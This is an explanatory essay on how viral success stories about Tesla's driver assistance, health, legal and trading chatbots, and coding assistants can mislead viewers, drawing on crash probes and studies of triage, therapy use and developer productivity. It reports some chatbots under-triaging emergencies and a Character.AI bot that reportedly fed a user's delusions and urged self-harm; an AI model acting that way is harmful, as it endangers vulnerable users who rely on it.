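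A more recent case shows why early accounts of crashes should be treated with caution. After a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a resident, the driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported that the NTSB found he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the system. Neither article links the crash to videos.

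Even when investigators confirm that a driver was inattentive, the system may also be at fault. In 2022 NHTSA examined Autopilot crashes involving emergency vehicles. Available video showed that drivers should have seen the vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact, or about 760 feet away at 65 miles per hour. But the agency also wrote that a driver's misuse of a car "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", according to Fortune (2022). NHTSA later concluded that Autopilot's safeguards were too weak for the amount of control the system had over the car, according to Krishnamoorthi's office. In 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles to ensure drivers paid more attention.

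*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more fatal crashes in federal records in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on. The records are redacted, so outsiders can learn little about these cases. Even complete records from the car would not show which videos a driver had watched. Investigators would have to question survivors and relatives, or examine the driver's online accounts, to find out.

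### Videos that teach limits

Owners can fairly reply that videos also show what the system can't do. The driver who nearly had a head-on collision in 2015 published a clear warning within a week of Autopilot's release. Some drivers deliberately look for the software's weaknesses. One driver interviewed by Nordhoff and colleagues used an app to pick randomly from a couple of hundred local addresses, then let FSD Beta drive there and looked for situations that needed correction. Another repeated the same routes to see what each update had improved. Nordhoff and colleagues don't say whether either driver posted their results.

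Owners also criticize one another. CleanTechnica's *You (Yes, YOU!) Can Fall Asleep While Using ADAS* (2022) describes a television crew asking Tesla drivers at a charging station that year about footage of a man who seemed to be asleep at the wheel. Most of them condemned him, but one insisted that Autopilot would have noticed and stopped the car. When a Model X owner filmed his car from the passenger seat, the fan site Tesla Oracle called the stunt "utter nonsense" in *Don’t try this*. Someone replied to the nurse's video with "Babe no this is illegal and dangerous."

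Personal experience can make criticism of these videos more convincing. One driver told Nordhoff and colleagues about a video of a man in Canada who kept his hands in his lap. "Clearly, he hasn't experienced the things that I've experienced", the driver said, because things can go wrong very quickly. This driver had seen the system fail and rejected the demonstration, but a newcomer would have no such experience to judge it by.

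Regulators also use published reports of failures. NHTSA cited test drives in MotorTrend, Business Insider and Forbes when it opened an investigation of FSD's traffic violations. In September 2026 someone asked the agency to investigate whether Tesla's driverless taxis speed in school zones, supporting the request with three video links, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The agency agreed to evaluate the allegation.

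A video of a failure can still make viewers overconfident. Some viewers of the 2015 video might conclude that the system is dangerous. Others might conclude that an attentive driver can always prevent a crash, because this driver grabbed the wheel in time. Drivers who reacted too late are less likely to post videos, since they may have been killed.

### Full Self-Driving in late 2026

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) still requires constant supervision in privately owned cars, and Tesla now sells it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla says that drivers must be "fully attentive" with their hands on the wheel, but many drivers say the system lets them take their hands off for long periods, Shepardson reported. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Europe has approved FSD based on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed.

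NHTSA has two major investigations of FSD under way. It opened one in October 2025, covering nearly 2.9 million vehicles, after reports that cars using the software had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. Accardi's *3 Million Teslas Under Investigation For Dangerous Driving Using FSD* reports that the agency was reviewing 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

The other investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles and concerns fog, glare and other conditions that reduce visibility. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis will assess whether the software detects when its view is degraded and alerts the driver early enough to respond (NHTSA, 2026). The agency had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. Tesla told regulators that newer software would have prevented three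 of the nine, according to Newsday. The alerts matter to anyone who assumes that no alert means the car's view is clear, as a driver who is reading or asleep must.

Claims about FSD's overall safety conflict. In the critical blog post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) reports Tesla's claim that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, but disputes the company's methods. Motorhead counted 950 crashes from January to September 2026 in which a Tesla was using driver assistance and airbags deployed, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. More driving with the system on would not fully explain the increase, because Motorhead also found that the cars were covering fewer miles per collision. City driving rose from 36 to 42 percent of FSD mileage in Tesla's reports, so some of the deterioration may come from people using the software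 on harder roads rather than from worse software.

Even if Tesla's figure is right, it describes the software and an attentive driver working together. Suppose the software alone would crash once every 100,000 miles and drivers prevent 99 of every 100 such crashes. The recorded rate would then be one crash every 10 million miles. An owner who trusted that figure and slept at the wheel would face 100 times the recorded risk.

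Tesla also began a commercial service in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026, with a small number of Cybercabs, driverless taxis that have no permanent steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A Cybercab passenger can sleep through the trip, but an owner using FSD in their own Tesla has to stay alert. Viewers may easily miss this difference, especially since videos of both show a Tesla driving while the person inside does something else.

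## Chatbot success stories about health, law and money

Few people who see a screenshot of a chatbot interpreting a blood test know enough to tell whether the interpretation is right. A video of a driver-assistance system, by comparison, at least shows whether the car stayed on the road. A screenshot takes seconds to make and post, and it may leave out the question, the personal details the user gave earlier in the conversation, and any wrong answers that came before the one shared.

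Fluent writing makes errors harder to notice. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, health information online is often fragmented, inconsistent and hard for laypeople to evaluate, while chatbots combine it into coherent responses tailored to the details a user provides. When search results contradict each other, readers can tell that some must be wrong, but a single coherent answer gives no such warning unless the chatbot adds one.

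### A diagnosis that spread from Reddit to the press

In mid-2025 a Reddit user's story about ChatGPT went viral. According to PYMNTS's *Reddit Post Reignites Debate Over AI’s Role in Medical Advice*, the user had suffered for more than ten years from symptoms that spinal MRIs, CT scans, blood tests and checks for Lyme disease had not explained. After the user entered lab results and a symptom history, ChatGPT suggested a link to a mutation in the MTHFR gene. A doctor, whom the user described as "super shocked", confirmed the diagnosis, and vitamin B12 supplements "largely resolved" the symptoms.

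Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, shared the post on X. On July 6, Mishra (2025) wrote on the news site NewsX that ChatGPT had "helped doctors to solve a decade long medical mystery". In the user's account, however, the patient consulted ChatGPT and the doctor confirmed the result afterwards. The difference is small, but the news version makes it sound as though doctors had chosen to use the tool.

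If the user's account is accurate, it shows that ChatGPT can suggest a possibility that several doctors have not tested for. It is much weaker evidence that the mutation caused the symptoms. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT helped identify a genetic MTHFR mutation*, the user said that 7 to 12 percent of people have the mutation. If that is right, and ChatGPT suggested the mutation to 1,000 people whose symptoms had some other cause, 70 to 120 of them could truthfully report that a test had confirmed the suggestion. The Daily Dot pointed out that the mutation doesn't always cause symptoms. The improvement after taking B12 is better evidence than the genetic test, but one patient's recovery can't show what would have happened without the supplements.

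OpenAI also publishes such stories. Its Academy website features Lauren Bannon, who, according to OpenAI, credits ChatGPT with saving her life after a specialist diagnosed her with a form of rheumatoid arthritis. Like Tesla when it reposts praise from a happy customer, OpenAI can choose from a huge number of users, and readers of Bannon's story learn nothing about the others.

### Stories about emergencies

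In some of the best-known stories, a chatbot urges someone to get help quickly. Bethany Crystal of New York woke from a nap with red spots on her legs, and ChatGPT told her she needed "immediate evaluation for possible bleeding risk". Doctors found a rare autoimmune disorder that can cause low platelets, according to WBHM's *ChatGPT saved my life*. Freethink's *Second opinions in the age of ChatGPT* describes a Reddit post by a man whose wife developed a fever after having a cyst removed. She wanted to wait because her doctor had said the cyst was not infected, but ChatGPT told the couple to go to the emergency room, where it turned out she had sepsis.

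Chatbots have also helped with problems that develop more slowly. Epocrates describes a boy named Alex who had surgery for tethered cord syndrome, a spinal condition, after clinicians missed a birthmark that can be a sign of it.

Readers of these stories can safely copy the decision to go to the emergency room on a chatbot's advice. If they turn out to be fine, they have usually lost a few hours and some money. The danger is that readers may assume a chatbot would also recognize their own emergency, and so take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is seriously wrong.

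*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant. In more than half of the emergencies it was given, it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department. Suppose that 100 people with an emergency ask a chatbot that recognizes half of such cases. Fifty get a warning and may later post that it saved their lives. The other 50 are told they can wait, and some of them will be too ill to post anything.

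The test may overstate how often this happens in ordinary use. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared exam-style questions with messages written as a patient might write them. Five newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were right 63.6 percent of the time on the exam-style questions and 70.1 percent on the patient-style messages, which still left about three in ten answers wrong.

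### Praise and warnings about chatbots as therapists

Early videos about ChatGPT were mostly favorable. *Seeing ChatGPT Through Students' Eyes* (2023) examined 100 TikTok videos on uses of all kinds and classed 53 as promotional and 12 as critical. Only one was about ChatGPT giving wrong answers. The promotional videos also had far more views, likes and shares in total.

*It Listens Better Than My Therapist* (Haensch, 2025) examines how TikTok users respond to the use of chatbots for emotional support. Haensch searched TikTok for terms such as "chatgpt therapist", found 85 videos, and used a language model to sort 9,923 comments on them. About 20 percent of the comments favored using chatbots this way, 8 percent opposed it, and 7 percent were neutral or mixed. The rest expressed no clear view, and many were just emojis or tags.

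| Attitude in the comment | Writer had used a chatbot for support | Writer mentioned no such use |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 1,417 (73%) | 585 (40%) |
| Neutral or mixed | 434 (22%) | 219 (15%) |
| Unfavorable | 94 (5%) | 674 (46%) |

These comments could give a newcomer too much confidence in chatbots, because the people with experience are enthusiastic and most of the critics have none. People who tried a chatbot and gave up may not watch videos about AI therapists, and those who feel comforted can't necessarily tell whether the advice was sound. Privacy was the most common worry, with around 180 comments, while 128 mentioned misleading or unhelpful advice. Haensch also cites a Pew survey in which 79 percent of US adults said they would not want to use a chatbot for mental health support, so the commenters are far from typical.

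Reddit's mental health forums contain many more warnings. In *Like a Therapist, But Not*, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026) identified 5,126 posts in 47 of these forums, written between November 2022 and August 2025 by people who had used AI for emotional support or were asking about it. Language models classified 35 percent of the posts as positive, 22 percent as negative and 43 percent as neutral. About 51 percent named a risk, most often dependence on the chatbot, followed by worsening symptoms, then misinformation.

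Posters described the AI as useful in 59 percent of the posts. Few discussed trust, but more called the AI untrustworthy (10.6 percent) than trustworthy (6.7 percent). A person can find it helpful to write to a chatbot at night without believing what it says about medication.

Favorable comments outnumbered unfavorable ones by 2.6 to 1 on TikTok, and favorable posts outnumbered unfavorable ones by 1.6 to 1 on Reddit. This fits the idea that people go to video platforms to show successes and to text forums to discuss problems, though Haensch counted comments rather than videos. *Public sentiment analysis and topic modeling regarding ChatGPT in mental health* (2023) found that Reddit discussions of the subject grew more negative in ChatGPT's first year.

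It is unclear how many people start using chatbots because of such posts. Only 13.5 percent of the posts that Aghakhani and Rezapour studied mentioned encouragement from other people, and those posts were no more positive than the rest. Some users may also have forgotten where they got the idea. The survey *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT for self-diagnosis* found that 59 percent of respondents said they were likely to ask ChatGPT about medications, but only 26 percent were likely to recommend it to others for health or medication information. People who recommend it online may therefore be more confident in it than most users are.

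### Why another person's success may not transfer

In a randomized study at Oxford, chatbots did far better on their own than when people used them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. Three groups each used a different chatbot, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

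| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot mentioned one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Chatbot alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

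The first three rows show that correct information was lost at two steps. On average, the chatbots named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when given the full description, but only 69 percent of the time when they relied on what participants told them. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their answers, which lowered the rate by at least another 34 percentage points. The control group named relevant conditions more often than the people with chatbots did, and was about as good at choosing what to do.

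The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants also had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions, only 34 percent of which were correct. They did little better than chance, since 39 percent of the conditions in their final answers were correct. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

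Two participants sent a chatbot very similar messages describing symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The first participant could have posted a real screenshot of good advice, and a reader with the same symptoms might still have been told to lie down.

An answer that is safe for the person who posts it can be dangerous for someone who reads it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which included 15,555 conversations about health. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated most of these conversations safe but about one in five high-risk. It then rated the answers again with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier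 conversations, such as a chronic illness. With the profile, it rated about one in four of the conversations that had seemed safe as unsafe for that user.

The largest change was in conversations about fitness. They had looked among the safest, but were rated among the riskiest once the judge knew about users' conditions. Fasting or heavy lifting may be fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a history of surgery. A person who posts a chatbot's diet plan has no reason to list the illnesses they don't have, so readers may not realize that the plan could be unsafe for people who have them.

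These ratings measure risk, and nobody checked whether the advice harmed anyone. The judge was also not a clinician. But the conversations came from people with real concerns of their own, whereas participants in the Oxford study acted out a script and might have described their own symptoms more carefully.

### Newer models and better interviews

The chatbots in the Oxford study are now outdated, and newer ones know more medicine, but that doesn't necessarily solve the problem of users leaving out information. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, the share of high-risk conversations rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. The rise doesn't prove that the answers got worse. People may have asked the newer models harder questions, and a conversation counted as high-risk if any single answer did, so longer conversations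 were more likely to count.

Chatbots suggest more accurate diagnoses when they ask the questions. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of an agent built on Google's Gemini. One version let users lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving their final list of possible diagnoses, and were on average about 28 percent more accurate. The researchers counted a list as accurate if its top five entries included the diagnosis the participant reported getting from a clinician.

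The agents' lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. This is strong evidence that chatbots can help people with everyday symptoms, although the researchers worked for Google, which built the agents. But they measured the quality of the lists, not what people did with them. The Oxford participants lost the most accuracy when they had to choose from the chatbot's suggestions, and a better interview doesn't make that choice for them.

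Another trial avoided this difficulty by leaving the decision to a doctor. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a plain chatbot with two agents that helped people prepare for an appointment. It was offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health app. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive than the chatbot's and about as safe. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. Feeling prepared is weaker evidence than a better appointment, since people also reported benefits from the nonexistent AI-assisted computer mouse.

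There is much less evidence about whether people act on what chatbots tell them. According to *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, surveys found that many people were willing to use chatbots for self-diagnosis, but participants in experiments said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's. Both kinds of study mostly measured intentions. A viral story could lead thousands of people to ask a chatbot about their symptoms even if few of them then skip the doctor.

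### Legal victories and trading profits

Legal answers are easier to check than medical ones in one respect, because a cited case either exists or doesn't. Avianca's lawyers exposed the invented cases Steven Schwartz had cited by looking them up. Someone who copies a stranger's method and has no lawyer may not think to do this, just as Schwartz's colleague did not.

Courts also record such failures, so anyone who searches will find detailed accounts of what went wrong. But a victory may be hard to interpret, even if the post about it is honest. A tenant might win because the landlord missed a deadline, then credit the chatbot. A reader who files the same argument in another state, against a landlord who contests the case, could lose.

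Trading results are easy to see, but luck is hard to rule out. Suppose 1,024 people ask a chatbot each week whether a share price will rise or fall, and its answers are no better than coin tosses. After ten weeks, on average one of them will have received ten correct predictions in a row. That person can post every prediction and bank statement, and the record will look like proof of skill. The other 1,023 have less impressive records, and even professional traders are more likely to mention their gains than their losses.

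Someone selling a trading method can exploit this by running many accounts and showing only the best. The offer to sell is also a reason for doubt, because the owner of a chatbot that reliably predicted prices would probably earn more from trading than from subscriptions.

### How users reinforce and correct one another

Some users come to believe that a chatbot has special insight or is awake, and talking to others who agree may strengthen that belief. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that users' expectations can shape a chatbot's replies, so a newcomer who copies a prompt from a group of believers may get the reply the group predicted. If fifty members post similar replies, all fifty may come from the same model answering nearly the same prompt, in which case they confirm one another less than they seem to.

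People also use forums to ask for help. In a post collected by Aghakhani and Rezapour, one person wrote that they had used Character.AI, a service for talking with fictional characters, during psychotic episodes. They said the bot fed their delusions and told them to hurt themselves, and that they did not know how to stop. This person already knew the chatbot was harmful, so correcting overconfidence would not have been enough.

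Patients also get knowledge from one another that they don't get from a chatbot. For *The Labor of Storytelling*, Goel, Mott and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people with chronic illnesses. The participants used AI to organize their experiences and rehearse difficult conversations, and turned to patient communities to learn from people who had lived with an illness. Those who came to trust AI did not always rely on it more.

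A community could usefully share better ways to ask chatbots for help. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues gave three current models four medical problems that began with vague messages, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply offered self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The researchers then added a general instruction to ask the most urgent questions first, challenge unsafe plans and write a summary for a clinician. With this instruction, no first reply began with self-care advice, and 10 of the 12 conversations included a summary, compared with none before.

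An instruction like this should help other people more than a screenshot of somebody else's answer, because it makes the chatbot ask about their own situation. But it doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will start with the right questions. The vomiting patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, which can be an emergency, but even with the instruction, only one of the three models began by asking about chronic illness or medication.

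## Coding assistants in forums and demonstration videos

Programmers can check an AI system's work more easily than patients can check a diagnosis, because they can run the code. But watching a program run on someone else's screen proves very little. Someone who sees a coding agent build an app in ten minutes may conclude that the agent would save them time, that its code is correct, that its code is secure, or that they too could build a product people would use. Any of these beliefs can be right while the others are wrong.

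### Learning from other developers' posts

Cheng and colleagues interviewed 17 developers online in July and August 2022, including one who had watched a video of GitHub Copilot and thought "that's how it would work for me too". The researchers used Reddit, Twitter and LinkedIn to recruit people who had read or posted about tools that generate code, and paid them $50 each. Fifteen were men, and the median programming experience was ten years. In interviews of about an hour, the developers explained what they meant by trust and how online communities had affected it, and the researchers sorted their answers into themes. At the time, tools such as Copilot, Tabnine and Kite mostly suggested the next lines of code, so the interviews are better evidence about how developers learn from one another than about current products.

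Cheng and colleagues identified two ways that communities affected trust. Developers learned from other users' experiences what a tool could do, and they used signals such as votes to help judge a particular piece of code.

Some developers used other people's experiences to decide which tasks to give a tool. They were learning where it fails, which a selection of its best results can't teach. One looked for somebody who had already tried a given kind of task before trusting the tool with it. Another could not get good suggestions from Kite in a project that mixed programming languages, learned from other users that it was weak in some of them, and decided to stick to one language. A third joined a thread that was trying to work out which prompt had led Copilot to a wrong suggestion, and wanted more such discussions.

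Threads about security made some users more careful. Participants had seen posts about Copilot suggesting other people's private keys, the secret codes that give access to accounts and servers. One recalled a discussion of a security breach caused by code that Copilot had written, and said they would now verify code before publishing it. A young programmer learned only from a debate on GitHub that Copilot's suggestions might raise licensing problems. None of them gave up the tool over this, but the researchers did not check whether anyone's habits had changed.

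Communities could also discourage people too much. One participant usually didn't try a tool if the negative reviews concerned the function they needed. That is sensible if the reviews are accurate and recent, but anyone who follows this rule will never find out when the tool improves. Another participant dismissed claims they could not verify as "misinformation", so a true report of success might not have persuaded them.

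Participants complained that posts left out failures and real projects with many files, which they wanted to see rather than set exercises. One suggested that people leave Copilot running during their normal work and show whatever happened. Such a recording would be much closer to a fair sample than a planned demonstration. When introducing friends to Copilot, one participant showed them both a complex function it got right in the language OCaml and the simple HTML it got stuck on.

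Posts also lacked details of the set-up, such as the poster's editor settings, so viewers could not reproduce the result. Good posts take effort to write. One participant didn't care about appearing perfect when discussing Copilot with friends but was very conscious of how a public post would look. Someone who polishes a post may well cut the parts where the tool failed.

In their interview study, Cheng and colleagues wrote about "appropriate trust" but did not compare anyone's expectations with a tool's success rate, so a developer who felt their trust was well calibrated may have been wrong. They also recruited only people already active in these communities, and all four researchers worked or interned at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

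### Votes on code that many people have used

Developers in the interviews often judged code by how others had received it. On the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, members vote on answers, and the person who asked the question can mark one as accepted. One participant took this as "some guarantee" that the code would at least run. Another was happy to copy code from a member with many badges, because "he probably knows what he's doing".

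Votes on an answer are social proof, but they rest on better evidence than a video's popularity does, since some of the voters have used the code. Discussions can add to that evidence. Copilot had given one participant a bug-free but inefficient function, and the participant thought that Stack Overflow's members would have pointed out the inefficiency and explained how to fix it. A large number of votes can still be misleading. Another participant observed that a thousand people may vote for an answer while two or three security specialists warn in the comments that it is unsafe.

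Such votes are useful because many people use the same answer. A coding agent writes new code for each project, so nobody else has tried it. Votes for the agent, or for a post about it, don't show whether that code is safe. Developers have also become less likely to look at votes on answers. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64 percent visit the site less for simple questions, while 16 percent visit more often to check the sources of AI answers.

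### Expected, felt and measured speed

In a 2025 trial, programmers felt faster with AI but worked more slowly, which shows that sincere praise for a coding assistant can be wrong. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

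| Source of the figure | Time with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes without it |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured time | 119 minutes |

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. But they were wrong about whether AI would save them time.

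Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could easily be mistaken for taking less time.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had only 16 developers, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 percent more time. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers knew them so well that an AI had less to add. Becker and colleagues warned that the result does not rule out large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The experts who wrongly forecast a large gain did so even though they had been told about the developers and their projects.

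### Measuring speed when people won't work without AI

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but had trouble because developers had come to depend on them. In February, METR (2026) reported raw results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

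The true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, although lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) may also have deterred them. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that developers expected AI to help most.

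*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the experiment's data and estimated a 6 percent gain overall, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If that difference is real, developers had begun to recognize where the tools helped, even if they still overestimated how much.

Surveys avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but they measure what people believe about AI's effect. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question's wording. The two can differ because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. A researcher may get an interactive dashboard in a tenth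 of the usual time but have little need for it. A post that compares the minutes a job took with the days it "would have taken" has the same weakness.

METR examined seven respondents who reported a gain in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could check the public work of two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Another respondent seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented, as they are among people who post videos.

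### Twice the output with less human review

By 2026 at least one company had evidence of a large gain in output that didn't depend on developers' impressions. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

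It is less clear how much of this doubling came from AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI tools, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and found that developers produced about 1.5 times as much afterward. AI's full effect could be anything up to the doubling, since better models and automated reviewers may have helped everyone at once. Output rose by only about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. A newcomer who copies a heavy user's tools may therefore be disappointed for months, or permanently if the heavy user was already more productive before using AI.

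When developers adopted AI, the gain was also much larger in newer projects (44 percent) than in those created before 2022 (12 percent, which could have been due to chance). This fits the slowdown METR found in large, mature projects. A video of somebody starting a program from scratch shows the tools where they help most, while many viewers work on code that is ten years old.

Correctness is harder to judge than speed. The share of reverts, changes that undo an earlier change, did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both figures should have risen if AI had filled the company's software with obvious faults, so these results are evidence against the claim that AI-written code is mostly rubbish.

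Meanwhile, the share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. Because the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes, the number that no human had reviewed grew about ninefold. The share of changes on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39 to 21 percent, and many of the other human reviews were approvals without comment.

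A stable revert rate doesn't show that the unreviewed code is secure, because someone has to notice a fault before they can undo the change. If, both before and after the company adopts AI, one change in 500 contains a security flaw that nobody notices, tripling the number of changes triples the number of flaws without affecting the revert rate. He et al. ruled out a sudden drop in quality but not a slow one, and they acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain.

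### From more code to finished products

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the extra code reaches the public. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

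| What the developer produced | Increase after adopting all three generations |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17 times as many |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 30% |

A developer who posts that they now write 17 times as much code may be telling the truth, yet their users get only 1.3 times as many releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and they estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both count equally, which is an assumption made here to keep the arithmetic simple, the output of a stage is

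Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is what arrives from the previous stage and H is human effort. The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity (1 − 1/0.25). When A and H are both 1, output is 1. Doubling A while H stays the same raises output by 21 percent. Multiplying A by ten raises it by 26 percent, and an unlimited supply of code would add almost nothing more.

A post announcing "I built this in a weekend" is good evidence that an AI can help someone build an app, but not that anyone will want it. Demirer and colleagues also examined new apps on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store but hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen on any of the four, and a larger share failed to find even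 a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

These averages cover several years of tools and leave out software that companies write for their own use. App store data would not include, for example, a small program that saves a clerk an hour a week.

### Building software without reading the code

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for building software by telling an AI what you want and accepting its code without reading it closely. People who work this way judge a program mainly by whether it seems to work, so they will notice a broken button but not a security flaw that lets strangers read their customers' data.

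In a forum where nobody reads the code, members can warn one another about high bills and crashes, but they may never mention security because none of them would recognize a flaw. A newcomer could easily take that silence as a sign that the code is secure. Cheng and colleagues found that beginners relied on more experienced members to learn about security problems, so a group made up only of beginners would lack that source of warnings. According to Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, as cited by He and colleagues, the ability to evaluate and debug AI-written code is still concentrated among experienced developers.

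Experience also affects who benefits. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes an analysis of more than 30 million contributions by roughly 160,000 GitHub developers. Less experienced programmers used AI the most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. An expert's honest video can therefore mislead beginners about what they will achieve. At the company that He and colleagues studied, however, gains did not differ significantly between junior and senior engineers. Those juniors had colleagues and automated systems to check their work, which somebody building an app alone at home may not have.

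Professionals skip reviews too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organizations. Changes with traces of AI use were less likely to get a formal human review than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very prolific people caused it. Among contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50 percent before coding agents came into use, and it then fell below 30 percent. Most developers in these projects were apparently no more likely to let AI-written code through without review than their own.

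Developers disagree online about how to deal with all this unread code, and a reader looking for advice finds warnings, homemade solutions and advertising side by side. The material collected for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* includes an article headed "AI Hasn't Made Developers Faster, It's Made Their Review Queues Longer!" It also includes a description of a system in which Claude writes the code, OpenAI's Codex reviews it and a third tool sorts the problems, as well as a post in which the company Qodo announces that its product beat Claude in a test of code review.

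### Giving an agent access to live systems

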